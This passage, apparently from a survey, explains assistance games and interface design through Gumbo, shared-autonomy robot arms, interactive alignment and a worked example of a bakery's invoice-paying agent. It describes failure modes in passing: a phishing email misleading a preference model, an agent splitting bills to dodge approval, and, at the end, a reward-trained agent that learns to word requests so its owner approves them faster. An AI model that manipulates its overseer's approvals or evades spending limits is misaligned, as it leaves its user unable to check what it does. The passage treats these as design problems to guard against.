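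Users can read, edit and delete the statements, much as Maes had recommended. When 18 people judged statements the system had inferred from their email, they rated 76 per cent accurate, and its confidence scores, when wrong, were mostly too low. Five people then used Gumbo for five days, and two asked to keep it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. Gumbo also decides whether to interrupt using a language model's estimates of the costs and benefits, so it could describe a user accurately but misjudge how much she minds being interrupted.

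### Sharing a joystick

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot control the same movement. Someone with limited use of her hands might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. *AssistanceZero* counts two papers on shared autonomy by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) and by Shervin Javdani and colleagues (2015) among the first small assistance games.

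A simple method blends the two movements:

v = (1 − α)u + αr

where u is the movement she asks for, r is the one the robot would choose, and α is the robot's share, which usually rises with its confidence. Suppose she pushes left towards a glass at 10 centimetres per second, but the robot is confident that she wants the mug on the right. With α at 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres per second while she is pushing left.

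A better robot would treat her push as evidence that it had guessed wrong. It would lower its probability that she wants the mug, and lower α with it, until the arm followed her. She would not need a separate override, because the same joystick movement steers the arm and corrects the robot's belief. The design still depends on a good model of her mistakes, because a robot that dismissed her push as a tremor would keep moving toward the mug. It would also help if the robot lit up the object it had chosen, so that she could correct it before the arm had moved far.

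### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

A joystick can signal only a few directions, but a person can ask a language model for almost anything in a sentence. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) describe three kinds of agreement that the person and the system then need. *Specification alignment* concerns what the system should do, *process alignment* how it should do it, and *evaluation alignment* whether the person can check and understand the result.

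In the running example, a user asks a coding assistant for an app to manage her to-do list. The assistant could first describe the app it intends to write, including the programming language and whether users can delete items. It could then say which software libraries it will use. After writing the app, it could run it in a protected environment where she can try it.

In assistance-game terms, the first step gives the machine evidence about θ. It may also teach the user what the machine can do, which Terry and colleagues include in this step. Such teaching is unnecessary in the basic game, which assumes that the person already knows which actions the machine can take. Terry and colleagues' account of process alignment allows for a user who wants to write some of the code herself so that she can learn.

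Terry and colleagues set aside deceptive AI and most safety questions, so their framework does not cover a machine that works against its user's controls. *SPEAR* (2026) extends their approach to agents that plan and use tools. It defines alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems develop and repair a shared understanding, an appropriate division of agency, and a level of reliance that fits what the system can do. This definition is broader than inferring θ and much harder to measure.

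### An agent that pays a bakery's invoices

Ines owns a bakery that receives about forty invoices a week, and she wants an agent to pay them. This week, the flour supplier has billed her for sacks that arrived mouldy, and she has complained by email. The rent is due on the last day of the month, and she always waits until then to pay it because money is tight. Someone posing as the company that repaired her oven has sent a bill for 2,000 euros, with a new account number.

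An agent built only on Russell's principles would learn from her emails and past payments. It would hold back the money for the flour and wait to pay the rent. It would have little doubt that she wants to pay for the repair, but would still message her to ask whether to pay the repair company 2,000 euros. She would remember the repair and say yes. The agent would be right that she wanted to pay for the repair, but wrong about who would get the money, and she could not have noticed that mistake from its question.

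Software built only on Shneiderman's principles would list the invoices and highlight the new account number. Ines would phone the repair company and discover the fraud. To avoid approving forty payments a week, she has told the software to pay any bill on arrival if it matches an order. The flour bill matches an order, so the software pays it. It also pays the rent three weeks early, which leaves her short for wages. She could have written a rule for each case, but she didn't think of either in time.

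A joint design would start with an agent that learns what its user wants and a screen that lets the user judge what the agent proposes. Each addition to this design would deal with a particular failure.

| Addition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent learns from her emails and past payments | Paying for mouldy flour because the bill matches an order |
| Requests show the old and new account numbers together | Approving a fake bill because the company's name is familiar |
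| Only her own messages and actions count as evidence of her wishes | A stranger's email changing what the agent thinks she wants |
| The agent treats her spending limit as one of her wishes | Splitting a large bill to avoid asking her |
| The bank blocks new accounts until she confirms them by phone | A confident agent paying a fraudster without asking |
| Payments go out the next morning | Losing money through a mistake she notices that evening |
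| An accountant checks a sample of payments made without a question | An error that nobody sees because the agent never asked |
| The contract states who bears which losses | Ines paying for the vendor's mistakes |

The rule about strangers' emails addresses a problem that Gumbo's developers encountered. One participant's model drew a fairly confident but false conclusion about the participant's interests from a phishing email. A payment agent has to read messages from strangers because bills arrive that way, but it should not learn its owner's preferences from them.

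The last two rows depend on people and institutions outside the software. Improving the system's prior or its interface would not make the vendor accountable for its mistakes.

### How the screen changes the machine's decision

In the off-switch game, whether the machine defers to a person depends on how often she errs and how burdensome it is to ask her. The interface affects both, and the bakery example uses invented figures to illustrate by how much.

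Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the repair bill is fake. Paying a genuine bill promptly is worth 60 euros to Ines, and paying a fake one loses her 2,000. Paying without asking is therefore worth 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 18.80 euros, so the agent would rather pay than do nothing. Let k be the chance that she spots a fake bill when the agent asks, w the chance that she rejects a genuine one, and c the cost of her time. The advantage of asking over paying immediately is

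40k − 58.8w − c

A poor screen shows only the company's name and the amount. She spots 15 per cent of fakes, rejects 5 per cent of genuine bills, and spends eight minutes, worth 4 euros, searching old emails. Asking her is worse by about 0.90 euros, so the agent pays without asking. A good screen shows the two account numbers side by side. With it, she spots 90 per cent of fakes, rejects 1 per cent of genuine bills, and spends 1 euro's worth of time. Asking her is then better by about 34 euros.

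The agent has the same objective and the same beliefs about the bill in both cases. An engineer who saw it pay without asking might try to lower its confidence, but redesigning the screen would be an easier fix.

The screen also affects what the agent can learn from her answer. Her approval lowers the probability that the bill is fake from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent on the poor screen, and to 0.2 per cent on the good one. Approval is therefore strong evidence that the bill is genuine only on the good screen, and an agent that ignored this difference would draw the wrong conclusions from her approvals.

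However, a good screen does not make up for a bad prior estimate of fraud. If the agent had put the chance of fraud at 0.1 per cent, asking would be better by only about 20 cents, even with the good screen. If Ines were also slightly less attentive, the agent would pay without asking. The bank's rule about new accounts should therefore not depend on the agent's estimate.

The company that makes the agent could measure k and w by sending test customers fake bills. The tests would have to run for a whole week, because Ines may be more careful with the first request than with the fortieth. As with Gumbo's suggestions, each unnecessary question may reduce the value of the next, and the agent should take that into account when deciding whether to ask. The tests would also show whether a better screen makes such an agent ask more often, which is still a prediction of the theory.

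Tests of the agent's language model alone would miss all this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes the general point that a model can give correct answers and fail its users if they cannot verify those answers. The bakery's two screens could use the same model, with the same benchmark score, while one let through 85 per cent of the fake bills it showed her and the other let through 10 per cent.

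Joint design also creates its own risk, because an agent that writes its own requests controls part of the evidence it receives. An agent that shares Ines's payoff has no reason to mislead her, but one that earns reward for paying on time may learn that she approves faster when a request begins with "urgent" and puts the account number at the bottom. The designers should therefore set the layout of the requests themselves, so that the agent cannot change it.
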